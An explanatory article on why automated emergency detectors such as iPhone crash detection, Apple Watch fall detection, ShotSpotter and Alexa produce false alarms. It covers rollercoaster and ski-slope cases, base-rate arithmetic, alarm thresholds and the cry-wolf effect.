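# False alarms in automated emergency detection: rollercoasters, ski slopes, gunshot sensors and broadcast audio

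## What automated emergency detection does and how it goes wrong

Automated emergency detection uses sensors and software to recognise a car crash, a fall, gunfire or a spoken call, and to raise an alarm without a person deciding to. In the autumn of 2022 a woman rode Mystic Timbers, a wooden rollercoaster at the Kings Island amusement park in Ohio, with her new iPhone in a bag. During the ride the phone called emergency services on 911 and played a recorded message that its owner "was in a severe car crash and is not responding to their phone", as WCPO's *iPhone 14 calls 911 when users ride Kings Island roller coasters* reported. Responders went to the ride and found nobody in trouble, according to Android Authority's *iPhone 14 is reporting roller coaster rides as car crashes to 911* (2022), and the owner rang back to say she was fine.

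The county's dispatch centre, which answers emergency calls and sends responders, took a dozen such calls from the park's coasters in about three weeks. The phones had not malfunctioned, since a coaster train does go fast and stop hard. Jess Kropczynski, who teaches information technology at the University of Cincinnati, told WCPO that the feature had "found the thing it was set to find". The calls were still false alarms, because a false alarm is an alert that goes out when no emergency of the kind the system looks for is happening, however accurately the sensors have measured what did happen.

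Phones, watches, street microphones and smart speakers can all raise such alarms. They are simple examples of embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot or other device.

### Four families of system

Crash detection runs on phones and watches. Apple says its version, which arrived with the iPhone 14 in September 2022, detects severe front, side and rear collisions and rollovers in passenger cars. It uses the device's motion sensors and its microphone, which picks up sound levels typical of a crash. Unless the owner cancels, the device calls the emergency services directly, gives its coordinates and messages any emergency contacts the owner has listed. Nobody else checks the evidence before a dispatcher answers, and some dispatchers think somebody should. Trina Dummer was interim director of emergency services in Summit County, Colorado, when skiers'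 devices were calling her centre by mistake. In The New York Times' *My Watch Thinks I'm Dead* (2023), she says that Apple "needs to put in their own call center" if it wants to offer the feature.

Fall detection is older, and Apple added it to its watch in 2018. According to The New York Times, the algorithm uses the path of the wrist and the acceleration at impact. After a hard fall, the watch taps the wearer's wrist, sounds an alarm and shows a message. According to Apple, the watch makes no automatic call while it detects movement, and waits for the wearer to respond. If the wearer stays still for about a minute, it starts a countdown and then calls the emergency services, again without anyone reviewing the alert first. It also sends a message to the wearer's emergency contacts.

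Gunshot detection covers streets and has no single user. *Gunshot Detection* (Mares, 2022), a guide for police departments, explains how it works. Microphones spaced across a neighbourhood pick up a gun's muzzle blast. Sound travels about 343 metres in a second, so a microphone 343 metres farther from the gun than another records the bang a second later. The software uses several such delays to work out where the shot came from. An algorithm classifies the noise as gunfire, fireworks, a backfiring exhaust and so on. Some systems send the result to the police within seconds, without any human check. Others have a person review it first, which brings the total to about a minute.

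ShotSpotter, which SoundThinking sells to American police departments, uses human reviewers. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* says that the company's own acoustic specialists confirm each event before an alert reaches a 911 centre or an officer's phone. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* likewise says that the reviewers can overrule the software, and that they dismiss most of what the sensors pick up. These reviewers work for the vendor, far from the scene, and nobody on the street gets a prompt to cancel the alert.

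A smart speaker's voice trigger listens for a wake word, a word or phrase such as "Alexa" that activates the voice assistant. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, an Echo speaker compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word. When it finds a match, a light comes on and the speaker streams a recording to Amazon's computers, which interpret the request and carry it out. People review only a very small sample of these recordings, to improve the service, so no one checks a request before the computers act on it.

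A smart speaker misactivates when it starts listening although no one addressed it. This usually leads to an unwanted recording or command, but it does not send an ambulance. Amazon's *Call Urgent Response with Alexa Emergency Assist* states that Alexa does not support 911 calls by default.

Smart speakers belong with crash, fall and gunshot detectors partly because they now listen for emergencies too. According to Amazon's *Sound Detection FAQs*, Echo devices use their wake-word technology to recognise smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass. The owner gets a notification with a recording and has to judge whether to call for help. Amazon also offers a subscription in which saying "Alexa, call for help" connects a household to human agents at a monitoring company, who can request police, fire or ambulance crews.

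The other reason is that speakers make the coaster fault very easy to see. Fortune (2017) reported in January that a San Diego television presenter had said "Alexa" on air while talking about a child who had ordered a dollhouse through an Echo. Echo speakers in viewers' homes reportedly activated, and their owners complained of purchases they had not meant to make. The speakers had detected the right word, but it came from a television, where the presenter was talking to his colleagues and audience.

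### Five steps from sensor to alert

For all the differences in hardware, most of these systems go through the same steps.

1. They sense. An instrument turns something physical into numbers, such as the acceleration of a wrist or the loudness of a street.
2. They classify. Software compares the numbers with known patterns and picks a label: a crash, a hard fall, gunfire, the wake word.
3. They check the setting. A check of this kind is a context gate, a test such as "is this person in a car?" that must pass before an alarm can go out.
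4. They ask someone. A user gets a confirmation window, the time in which to cancel before the device calls for help, or a reviewer examines the evidence.
5. They alert whoever has to act, by a call, a message or a notification.

The order is not fixed, and the check on the setting varies the most. Apple partly described its own check after The Wall Street Journal staged crashes in a junkyard and found that iPhones missed some of them. *iPhone 14's Crash Detection Mistaking Roller Coaster Rides for Car Crashes* (MacRumors, 2022) reports Apple's explanation that the phones were not connected to Bluetooth or to CarPlay, its software for dashboard screens, and might not have travelled far enough before the impact. A Bluetooth connection and a few miles of travel are evidence that somebody is driving, but they don't measure how violent a collision is. Apple's reply is far from a full description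 of its algorithm, but it suggests that a violent jolt alone may not be enough to set off the alarm. Such a check can also prevent alarms for real impacts, as Apple's explanation implies happened here. And a check for speed and distance would do little to prevent false alarms on rollercoasters, which travel fast and cover a good deal of distance.

The watch's closest thing to a setting check comes after the first prompt, when it spends a minute registering whether the wearer is moving. Alexa's check comes even later. Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, a page for companies that build Alexa into their own products, describes a second test that Amazon's computers run after the device has begun to stream audio. If that test fails, the computers instruct the device to close the stream and turn off its light. By then the speaker has sent some audio that nobody intended to send, but it has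 not yet acted on that audio.

Gunshot systems have the least information about what is happening around the sound. According to the New York City Comptroller, ShotSpotter's reviewers examine the audio, the shape of the sound wave, how many sensors picked it up, and the direction it came from. These details describe the noise and don't show whether, for example, a street party is under way. The police may learn that from a camera near the spot, but only after they receive the alert.

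Asking the user can catch false alarms that the earlier steps let through, but only if the user notices the warning. The rider on Mystic Timbers had zipped her phone into a fanny pack and learned of the call only when she took it out and saw a screen full of missed calls from a dispatcher, as the travel blogger SharonKurheg recounts in *New Caution For iPhone & Apple Watch Users at Theme Parks*. Many skiers neither hear nor feel the warning under a helmet and several layers of clothing, according to The New York Times. The confirmation window is therefore weakest in some of the places that produce the jolts, because people there are strapped in, padded or surrounded by screaming.

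An automated alert leaves out most of the information that could have exposed a false alarm. A dispatcher hears a recorded voice announce a crash, perhaps with screams in the background, but cannot see the rollercoaster. In Warren County, which handles calls from Kings Island, staff log a crash with unknown injuries and send a police officer. "Not sending resources is not an option," the county's director of emergency services, Melissa Bour, told WCPO.

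### Three things that people call false alarms

A skier tumbles, the watch registers a hard fall, and the skier gets up unhurt. This is a real signal in a harmless setting, because the event the sensor is designed to detect did occur but nobody needed help. Another example is the presenter who said "Alexa" without meaning to give a command.

Better sensors do not solve this problem. Suppose two skiers fall with exactly the same forces, and one lands on soft snow while the other breaks a hip on the ice beneath it. Their watches record the same numbers, and more precise sensors would too. Any threshold low enough to detect the injured skier's fall also triggers a false alarm for the other, and raising it to prevent the false alarm means missing the injury. Real falls are seldom so perfectly matched, and a better sensor may detect a small difference in rotation or duration that is associated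 with injury. That would reduce the overlap between harmless and harmful falls, but some would remain because injury also depends on things the sensor does not measure, such as the age of the skier's bones.

The remedy has to come from other information, such as what the person does next, whether they answer, and who is nearby. Apple's minute of stillness is one such remedy. Another is the policy of Brett Schroetlin, the sheriff of Grand County, Colorado, who told The New York Times that his operators now ignore crash-detection calls from the slopes when no one is on the line. He relies on other skiers to call if a fall is serious, since people rarely fall there with no one passing by. That may well be sound on a busy slope, but it would be a poor rule for a hiker alone in a ravine whose watch had sent an identical call.

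Other false alarms come from look-alike signals, where the target event did not happen but something resembling it did, such as a firecracker that passes for a gunshot. Better sensing and classification can help here, because the two sounds have different causes and may differ in ways that a good microphone, a classifier trained on more examples or an experienced listener can pick up. ICJIA's *Police Technology*, an overview from a state criminal justice agency in Illinois, lists fireworks, backfiring cars and helicopters as sounds that may set off a false report, and says that human review can curb the problem. Look-alike signals also affect watches. Apple warns that its watch may mistake high-impact activity for a fall, and one owner in Colorado told The New York Times that his watch sounded its siren when he swung a hammer at a fairground strength game.

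Voice assistants face both problems. Amazon's verification test screens out words such as "election" and "Alexis", which sound like "Alexa", and also "Alexa" itself when it is spoken in an Amazon commercial. In the commercial the word is correct, and matching the acoustic pattern more closely would only make the error more certain, so the test has to detect some sign that the voice comes from a broadcast. Smoke-alarm detection also responds to the sound regardless of its source. Amazon's *Alexa Emergency Assist* recommends playing a recording of an alarm to the speaker in homes where pressing the test button might set off a security system.

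Some false alarms can be classed either as real signals in a harmless setting or as look-alikes. The Kings Island calls count as real signals because a coaster does stop hard, but someone who thinks of the feature strictly as a car-crash detector could fairly call the ride a look-alike. The right repair depends on whether the sensor readings differ. If a coaster's jolts have a pattern of their own, a better classifier can learn it. Apple released software updates in late 2022 that it said would reduce false calls, but where a ride and a wreck produce the same readings, the phone needs location data.

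An unconfirmed alert may not be a false alarm, because it means responders found no evidence either that there was an emergency or that there wasn't. According to the New York City Comptroller, police in New York sort ShotSpotter alerts into three groups. An alert counts as a confirmed shooting if there is evidence such as a gun, ballistic material, video or a witness. It is unfounded if the officers conclude that the noise was something else, such as firecrackers. It is unconfirmed if they arrive and find too little evidence to tell.

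Critics readily count the unconfirmed alerts as mistakes. SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* objects that people who fire guns do not wait for the police and often pick up their shell casings. Officers may therefore find an empty street after a real shooting, as they would after a firecracker, so an empty street does not show whether the alert was correct. Determining what happened in past cases takes evidence from outside the system, such as a victim who turns up at a hospital or a bullet hole reported the next morning. A new microphone or a better algorithm might change only how many such alerts go out in future. The police department maintains that later events may confirm some of these alerts, but the New York City Comptroller found that the department does not collect the data that would show how many.

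## Why most alarms about rare events are false

A detector can catch nearly every emergency and still raise mostly false alarms. Severe crashes and serious injuries are rare, so the detector spends almost all its time monitoring people who are fine. Over that many hours, even a tiny error rate can produce more false alarms than there are emergencies.

### Counting the alerts

Three quantities determine a system's positive predictive value, which is the share of its alerts that are true emergencies. The base rate is how often true emergencies occur during the hours the system monitors. Sensitivity is the share of those emergencies that the system detects. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per unit of exposure, such as per hour of driving.

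As an illustration with made-up figures, suppose there are 2 severe crashes in a million hours of driving. A crash detector with a sensitivity of 99% detects 1.98 of them on average. It also raises one false alarm per 100,000 hours, or 10 in the million. The dispatch centre therefore gets an average of 11.98 calls, of which about 17% concern a real crash. Most of the calls are false even though a driver would have to drive day and night for more than eleven years, on average, to set off one false alarm.

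Now suppose that skiers use the same device, that they suffer 2 serious injuries per million hours, and that their tumbles and hard stops set off one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

| Per million hours | On the road | On the slope |
|---|---|---|
| True emergencies | 2 | 2 |
| True alerts (99% sensitivity) | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| False alarms | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are true | about 17% | about 0.2% |

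The device is identical, but the base rate of the target event and the false-alarm rate both change with the setting. There are no cars on a ski slope, so the rate of car crashes is zero, and on a strict count every alert is false. The table uses a broader count, which includes serious ski injuries as true emergencies and assumes that a crash detector would catch 99% of those too. On that count, the share of alerts that are real falls from 17% to 0.2% entirely because the false-alarm rate is a hundred times higher. A false-alarm rate from road tests is therefore of little use for predicting what will happen on a mountain.

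The general formula is Bayes' rule, written here for events that are rare:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + false-alarm rate)

When real events are rare, the share of alerts that are true depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If the road detector caught every crash, that share would rise only from 16.5% to 16.7%, while halving its false alarms would raise it to 28%.

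In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software caught both and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be true. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, that share would still be 58%. But if it raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true, even if it caught every intrusion. Axelsson also assumed these figures, choosing them as reasonable for a small installation.

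The problem is just as severe for collision warnings in cars. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) pointed out that engineers had already built sensitive systems with low false-alarm rates, but that only a small proportion of their alarms would precede a real collision, because collisions are so rare.

### The same calculation in odds

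Bayes' rule has a second form, which shows how much an alert tells a dispatcher and makes it easy to add further evidence. It uses odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. To derive it, write down the probability of an emergency given an alert, then the probability of no emergency given an alert, and divide one by the other. The overall probability of an alert appears in both and cancels, which leaves:

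posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds of an emergency before the alert, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an alert is during an emergency than when there is none.

The odds that a given hour on the road contains a severe crash are about 1 to 500,000. The device raises an alert in 99% of hours with a crash and in 0.001% of hours without one, so the likelihood ratio is 99,000. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 5 that an alert is real, which is the same 17% as before. On the slope, the likelihood ratio is only 990, so the odds are about 1 to 505.

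An alert from the slope is still strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of a serious injury by 990, but those odds start out very small. More evidence, such as an unanswered countdown, multiplies the odds again if it adds new information, which a second reading of the same jolt does not.

The odds form can also be used to calculate how rare an event is from published figures. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a detector for plastic explosives in luggage that the US Federal Aviation Administration had considered. It would have flagged 95% of bags with explosives and 5% of bags without, a likelihood ratio of 19. In normal operation, it would have produced an estimated 5 million false alarms for each true one. Those figures imply that about one bag in 95 million contained a bomb.

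### Why "99% accurate" says little

Suppose a medical test is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Axelsson calculates that someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive outnumber the sick by about a hundred to one.

A phone or watch has far more chances to raise a false alarm than the medical test, because it tests its owner all day. If it classifies the owner's movements every five seconds, it makes 720 decisions an hour, and an error in 1% of the uneventful ones would cause about seven false alarms an hour. To limit false alarms to one per 100,000 hours, it could make only one such error in 72 million decisions. A phone with no crash detector at all would be right about all but about 2 of the 720 million five-second intervals in a million hours.

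A percentage of decisions has another weakness because it depends on how the engineers divide up time. A device that decides twice as often has twice as many chances to be wrong. Errors also come in runs, so a dozen suspicious moments on one coaster ride may lead to a single call. Counting false alarms per hour or per user-year avoids these problems. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites an American field trial of collision warnings in which 66 drivers covered 49,000 miles with the system on and got 0.45 false alarms per 100 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would get about one false warning a week.

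A false-alarm rate should be given in a unit that suits the person who has to deal with the alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a skier who spends 50 hours a season on the slopes will set one off about once every 20 seasons, and may reasonably think the watch is very reliable. At the same rate, if 10,000 people at a resort wear such watches for five hours a day, the local dispatch centre gets 50 false calls a day, and its dispatchers may reasonably think the watches are unreliable.

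### When a mostly false alarm is worth raising

An alarm can be worth raising even when it is probably false. Sensor evidence varies in strength, so someone has to choose how much is enough to trigger an alarm. Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime and post-war work on radar, treats this choice separately from the quality of the evidence.

*Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives the example of a hypothetical test for glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure in the eye. Healthy eyes and eyes with glaucoma overlap across a wide range of pressures. With the threshold at 20 units, the test flags 90% of people with glaucoma, but also half of healthy people. At 35 units, it flags very few healthy people but misses more than half of those with glaucoma. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only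 better evidence can reduce both. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of true cases found against the share of healthy cases flagged at every possible threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) traces the curve to post-war radar research, from which it spread to psychology.

Where to set the threshold depends on what the errors cost. Let *c* be the cost of a false call and *m* the cost of a missed emergency, and let *p* be the probability that this is an emergency. Calling for help risks a false call, at an average cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*. Not calling risks a missed emergency, at an average cost of *p* × *m*. Calling is better when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, and rearranging gives the rule:

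call when *p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *m*)

Here *m* is the extra harm from not calling, minus the cost of the response that a real emergency would have needed anyway. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), participants could pay $5 for protection against a possible $20 loss. If the loss occurred, participants without protection were $15 worse off than those with it, so the threshold was 5 ÷ (5 + 15), or 25%.

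In medical emergencies, *m* may be far greater than *c*. If a missed emergency does 1,000 times as much harm as a false call, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the ski slope alerts are above it because 0.2% of them are true. Over a million hours, the 1,000 false calls do 1,000 × *c* of harm, while the 1.98 true ones prevent 1,980 × *c*. Calling is then the right policy, even though 998 of every 1,000 calls are false. If a missed emergency does only 100 times as much harm, the slope alerts do more harm than good, but the road alerts are still well worth sending.

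This comparison uses the average alert, which can hide large differences between alerts. Some slope alerts may come from severe impacts and others from jolts that barely set off the alarm. The rule applies to each alert separately, so a device could be worth having on the slope and still send many calls that it shouldn't.

The value of *m* also depends on who else is around. The sheriff in Grand County ignores silent crash calls from the slopes and trusts other skiers to phone, which in effect assumes that *m* is small there.

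An older version of the rule, which Swets and colleagues credit to 1954 work on signal detection by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach. This is the prior odds against an emergency multiplied by *c* ÷ *m*. If the odds against a crash are 500,000 to 1 and missing a crash is 1,000 times as bad as making a false call, the evidence must be 500 times as probable in a crash as otherwise. A rarer emergency therefore requires stronger evidence to reach the same probability threshold.

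### Who bears the cost of a false call

The manufacturer chooses the threshold, but the dispatch centre bears most of *c*, the cost of a false call. Suppose that a missed emergency costs 100 times as much as a false call, and that 99% of the cost of each false call falls on dispatchers, responders and the people who wait longer for them. If everyone's costs are counted, the device should call when the probability of an emergency exceeds about 1%. A manufacturer that counts the full cost of missed emergencies but only its own and its customer's share of a false call would set the threshold at about 0.01%. The slope alerts, at 0.2%, fall between these thresholds, so the manufacturer has reason to send them even though the community would be better off without them.

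Real manufacturers won't bear the full cost of a missed emergency either, and the ratio between the two costs as they see them is what matters. Still, this is a good argument for the demand by Summit County's interim director of emergency services that Apple open its own call centre. That would transfer much of *c* to Apple, giving it a reason to reduce false calls.

Aviation had a similar problem with cockpit warnings. According to Swets and colleagues, a single aircraft that circles before landing because of a wind-shear alarm can strain air traffic control at a busy airport for several hours. Yet airlines and other buyers commonly specified a high detection rate for these alarms without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers complied.

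A threshold can stay in use after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. Swets and colleagues give the example of early HIV tests, whose makers set the thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood. Clinics then used the same thresholds to diagnose people in both low-risk and high-risk groups, although a false positive in diagnosis means a frightened patient and more testing. A crash detector on a ski slope also keeps its threshold, although the base rate of crashes and the consequences of errors have changed.

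People may neglect false alarms even when they are paying for the warnings. Ugarov and colleagues asked their 207 participants how much they would pay for warnings of differing quality, with a maximum bid of $5. When the probability of the loss was 10% or 20%, participants offered about 60 cents too much, on average, for warnings that gave false alarms but never missed. False alarms reduce a warning's value most at these low probabilities.

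### Crying wolf

The threshold rule treats every call as a separate event, but people remember the earlier ones. If false alarms make them slower to respond to the next alarm, the harm from each false alarm includes that delay as well as the time it wastes. Psychologists call this slowing the cry-wolf effect and have measured it in several experiments.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none of them. When people can't tell true alarms from false ones, matching means they ignore some real emergencies at random.

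In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that participants reacted quickly to warnings with a high predictive value and mostly slowly to those with a low one. This was close to the best strategy, given the experiment's bonuses and penalties. So slow responses need not be careless, and telling people to take every alarm seriously may not change much.

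*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. The alarm flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. Only how common faults were differed between groups, so the share of alarms that were true was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. In the second half of that experiment, the 10% group responded to only about 16% of alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups responded to almost all. Of the 35 people for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

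Ignoring alarms that were true only 10% or 30% of the time was the correct choice under the experiment's payoffs. Participants lost two points for either a false response or a missed fault, so *c* equalled *m* and the threshold for responding was 50%. Ignoring the same alarms would be a serious mistake for a dispatcher if a missed emergency did 1,000 times as much harm as a false call. The experiment didn't measure how much people's behaviour would change with higher stakes.

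In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, people checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. The effect stayed small when a check took about 14 seconds, though a heavier workload did make a difference. Checking also reduced how much participants got done in their other task. In the groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, they completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. A dispatcher who rings back a silent phone is making the same kind of check, which takes time away from other calls.

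People also seem to forgive a false alarm if they can see what caused it. Lees and Lee put 64 drivers in a simulator, in four groups of 16. One group had an accurate collision warning and one had none. The other two each got 17 warnings, only 5 of them for real threats. The 12 needless warnings came at random for one of these groups and at understandable moments for the other, such as when a parking car ahead shifted position.

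Only 29% of warnings were justified in either group, but drivers who got random false alarms rated their trust in the system at 2.5 out of 5, against 3.8 for those whose false alarms were understandable. They also slowed down less and swerved more often for most of the real threats. The drivers with understandable false alarms braked more often than any other group, including the one whose warnings were always accurate. In a final, very sudden emergency, the groups did not differ measurably.

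This is encouraging for cases where the signal is real but the setting is harmless. A skier who has just fallen knows why the watch is sounding and may keep trusting it. The dispatcher lacks that context, so even a false alarm with a clear cause may seem random to them.

Laboratory alarms are also true far more often than the ones in the slope example, and their consequences are mild. Evidence from real workplaces is less tidy but supports the same conclusion. Swets and colleagues report that the Federal Aviation Administration once ordered airlines to shut down collision-warning devices because they distracted pilots and controllers. On the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout killed 11 workers in 2010, the crew had switched off the general alarm so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m. Ugarov and colleagues say this may have added to the death toll.

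## How a phone decides that a car has crashed

Apple has not published the rules an iPhone uses to decide that its owner has been in a crash. The most detailed public account of how it could do so is a patent application, *Crash Detection on Mobile Device*. Majjigi, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2024) filed the first version for Apple in September 2023, a year after the feature went on sale. Another version, by Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, adds a measure of rotation that helps detect rollovers.

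A patent application describes designs that a company may want to protect, and the phones it sells may work differently. Apple's engineers give most of their numbers as examples and leave themselves free to combine or drop parts of the design.

### From a jolt to a probability

In this design, a low-power processor constantly checks the sensors for signs of a severe crash. When it finds one, it triggers a second processor that uses more power. The second processor retrieves recent readings of acceleration, rotation, air pressure, sound and GPS speed from temporary storage and divides them into four-second windows, each overlapping the next by two seconds.

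The software summarizes each window with measurements called features, such as the sharpest deceleration or the length of a loud burst. Apple's engineers used data from test devices to compare some of these features in crashes and harmless events, and chose values that are good indicators of a crash.

| Sign of a crash | Indicative value | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp deceleration | Peak above 5 g | A dropped phone also stops sharply |
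| Jump in air pressure, from an airbag or a crushed cabin | Above about 0.5 kPa | An open window weakens it |
| Very loud noise | Above 130 dB within 200 milliseconds | Any loud bang near the phone may match |

One g is the acceleration of a falling object. Hard braking on a dry road reaches about 1 g, while a car slowing at a steady 5 g would stop from 50 km/h in about two metres. Going up about 40 metres in a lift changes the air pressure by 0.5 kPa, but an airbag produces the same change in a fraction of a second. Sound at 130 dB is painful.

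A reading of 5 g is low for a crash. Ron Huang, Apple's vice president of sensing and connectivity, put the impact forces in severe crashes at over 100 g in an October 2022 interview with TechCrunch, *Apple offers a deeper dive into crash detection*. The accelerometer in the iPhone 14 measures up to 256 g. But other events can also produce forces that large. TechCrunch reports that the system needs several kinds of evidence at once, so dropping a phone in a moving car should not set it off.

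Software that detects hard braking has the same difficulty. *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) explains that a phone may be in a cup holder, on a mount or in the driver's hand, so a simple threshold on its raw acceleration cannot separate the car's movements from the phone's own.

A crash usually produces a jolt and a bang together, so Apple's design requires the two to occur within about two seconds of each other. This limit follows from the windows, because two events less than two seconds apart always share at least one. Events three seconds apart share one only half the time, depending on where the windows begin, and events more than four seconds apart never do.

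This rule discards many coincidences. Suppose a phone registers one strong jolt and one very loud noise in every hour of driving, at unrelated times. The two would fall within two seconds of each other only about once in 900 hours. This calculation does not hold when one activity produces both. If a rollercoaster brakes hard amid loud noise on every ride, the rule does little to prevent a false alarm.

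The rule is also looser when a watch and a phone work together. In one version, the watch holds back its data for five seconds so that the phone's sound readings can arrive. The windows on the two devices do not line up exactly, and the software may match events up to six seconds apart. The second device adds evidence, but the looser timing also makes the software more likely to match unrelated events.

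Several machine-learning models then use the features to estimate different things:

- whether there was a crash
- whether the car rolled over
- whether an airbag went off
- how hard the impact was, and from which direction
- whether a period of stillness followed.

The airbag estimate shows why the design needs more than one signal. According to the filing, airbags are three times more likely to deploy in a severe crash, presumably compared with a milder one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If one crash in ten were severe, an airbag deployment would raise the odds of a severe crash from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of only 25%.

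Rollovers need their own model because a phone in a trouser pocket may register little of the impact, although it does turn with the car. The software repeatedly estimates which way is down and uses the changes to work out the axis the phone is turning about. A slow turn that stays on one axis and adds up to a large angle indicates a rollover, whereas a phone tumbling loose around the cabin would keep changing its axis. A looping rollercoaster also turns its riders steadily about one axis, so this measurement alone could not distinguish the loop from a rolling car.

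Finally, a severity model combines the estimates into a probability that a severe crash has occurred. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the phone prepares to alert its owner. It normally checks that it has stopped moving before it gives the alert, then calls for help if nobody responds.

The threshold is set for severe crashes, so the phone should ignore some real ones. Kaiann Drance, who heads iPhone product marketing, told TechCrunch that being hit from behind in a minor collision in New York did not set off the feature. Drance presented this as correct behaviour, because Apple does not want to place many unnecessary 911 calls.

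### Checking whether the phone is in a car

The filing also describes versions in which an activity classifier uses acceleration and other readings to estimate whether the phone is travelling in a vehicle. Unless the classifier detects vehicle travel, the trigger cannot fire and the crash models do not run, however violent the jolt.

A gate like this should easily exclude someone who drops a phone while walking. To exclude a rollercoaster, the classifier would have to distinguish cars from other fast-moving things, and acceleration alone may not be enough.

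Apple executives told TechCrunch that the feature also uses Bluetooth and CarPlay connections, though it does not strictly need either. They said the phone can pick up road or engine noise and detect when the set of nearby Wi-Fi routers is changing faster than it would for someone on foot or on a bicycle.

A fast skier might pass the Wi-Fi test if there are routers along the slope. A CarPlay connection or engine noise would help to tell a road from a slope, because a skier would not normally have either. But many drivers do not use CarPlay, so requiring it would block alerts for their crashes.

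Huang said there was "no silver bullet" and that the decision was "not a straight equation". The speed before impact affects which signals the phone must detect afterwards, and the software then uses the change in speed, the force, the pressure and the sound together. No fixed number of signs has to be present. According to BGR's *Apple Execs Explain Crash Detection Amid Controversy Of False Positive Alerts*, the interview took place before the press reported the rollercoaster calls, so the executives did not discuss them.

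Apple's comments on the Wall Street Journal's junkyard test suggest that the phones on sale in 2022 weighed most of these cues together instead of requiring every one. According to iphonewalle's *Apple Responds to Video Testing Crash Detection Feature With Junkyard Vehicles* (2022), a copy of a MacRumors article, Apple said that signs of driving that the test lacked, including a GPS position on a real road, would have made an alert more likely. The microphone seems to have been an exception, since Apple said it turns on only when the phone detects driving.

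The rides at Kings Island passed whatever checks the phones applied that autumn. Requiring the phone to be on a road might have prevented those calls, but it would also block the automatic call from a car that has gone down a ravine, whose driver may need it most.

### Counting false alarms by the driving hour

The filing describes how Apple could measure false alarms once the devices are in use. Owners who agree to share their data send records of crash triggers to Apple's servers. A first check there separates probable crashes from probable non-crashes, and software then replays the recorded events through the crash detector. This gives *f*, the share of triggers that end in a false detection. Apple also calculates *T*, the average number of driving hours per trigger. Then:

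driving hours per false detection = *T* ÷ *f*

The filing calls the result a false positive rate, but it is the number of driving hours per false detection, so higher is better. In a hypothetical example, if a phone triggers once every 50 driving hours and one trigger in 2,000 leads to a false detection, the result is 100,000 hours.

False detections are rare, so a sample of fixed size might contain none. The design avoids this by sampling until a preset number of false detections is found. The precision then depends mainly on that number. With 100 false detections, the typical error is about 10%, however rare they are.

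Apple can use the results to adjust phones and watches that people already own by sending them new thresholds and weights over the air. The filing singles out one tuning parameter, which controls how severe a crash must be to trigger an alert. Limiting alerts to the most severe crashes produces few false calls but misses people hurt in lesser ones. A more permissive setting catches more of the lesser crashes, which are much more common and less often need an ambulance, but it also produces more false calls.

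Apple said two late-2022 updates, iOS 16.1.2 and watchOS 9.2, would reduce false calls, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to False Crash Detection Report* (2023). If the updates only raised a threshold, the phones will also miss more crashes.

Measuring false alarms over hours of driving makes sense if the gate always stops a phone outside a vehicle from raising one. If the gate fails, this measure can hide the failure because it leaves out time spent on ski slopes and rides, when a jolt is most likely to be harmless.

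Suppose that Apple's customers drive for 10 million hours and set off 100 false detections, or one every 100,000 hours. They also ski for 50,000 hours and set off another 50, or one every 1,000 hours. If Apple left out the detections on the slopes, it would still report one false detection per 100,000 driving hours. If it included them but still counted only driving hours, the figure would fall to one per 67,000 or so. Neither figure shows that false detections are a hundred times as frequent on the slopes. Apple could show this by reporting a separate rate for each activity, based on the hours spent on that activity.

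The data Apple used to build the feature may have had the same gap. According to iphonewalle, Apple trained its algorithms on more than a million hours of driving and crash records. TechCrunch reports that Apple also worked with crash laboratories, where engineers put phones on dummies, on mounts and elsewhere in the cars. Apple would not say how many crashes there were but implied that there were more than dozens.

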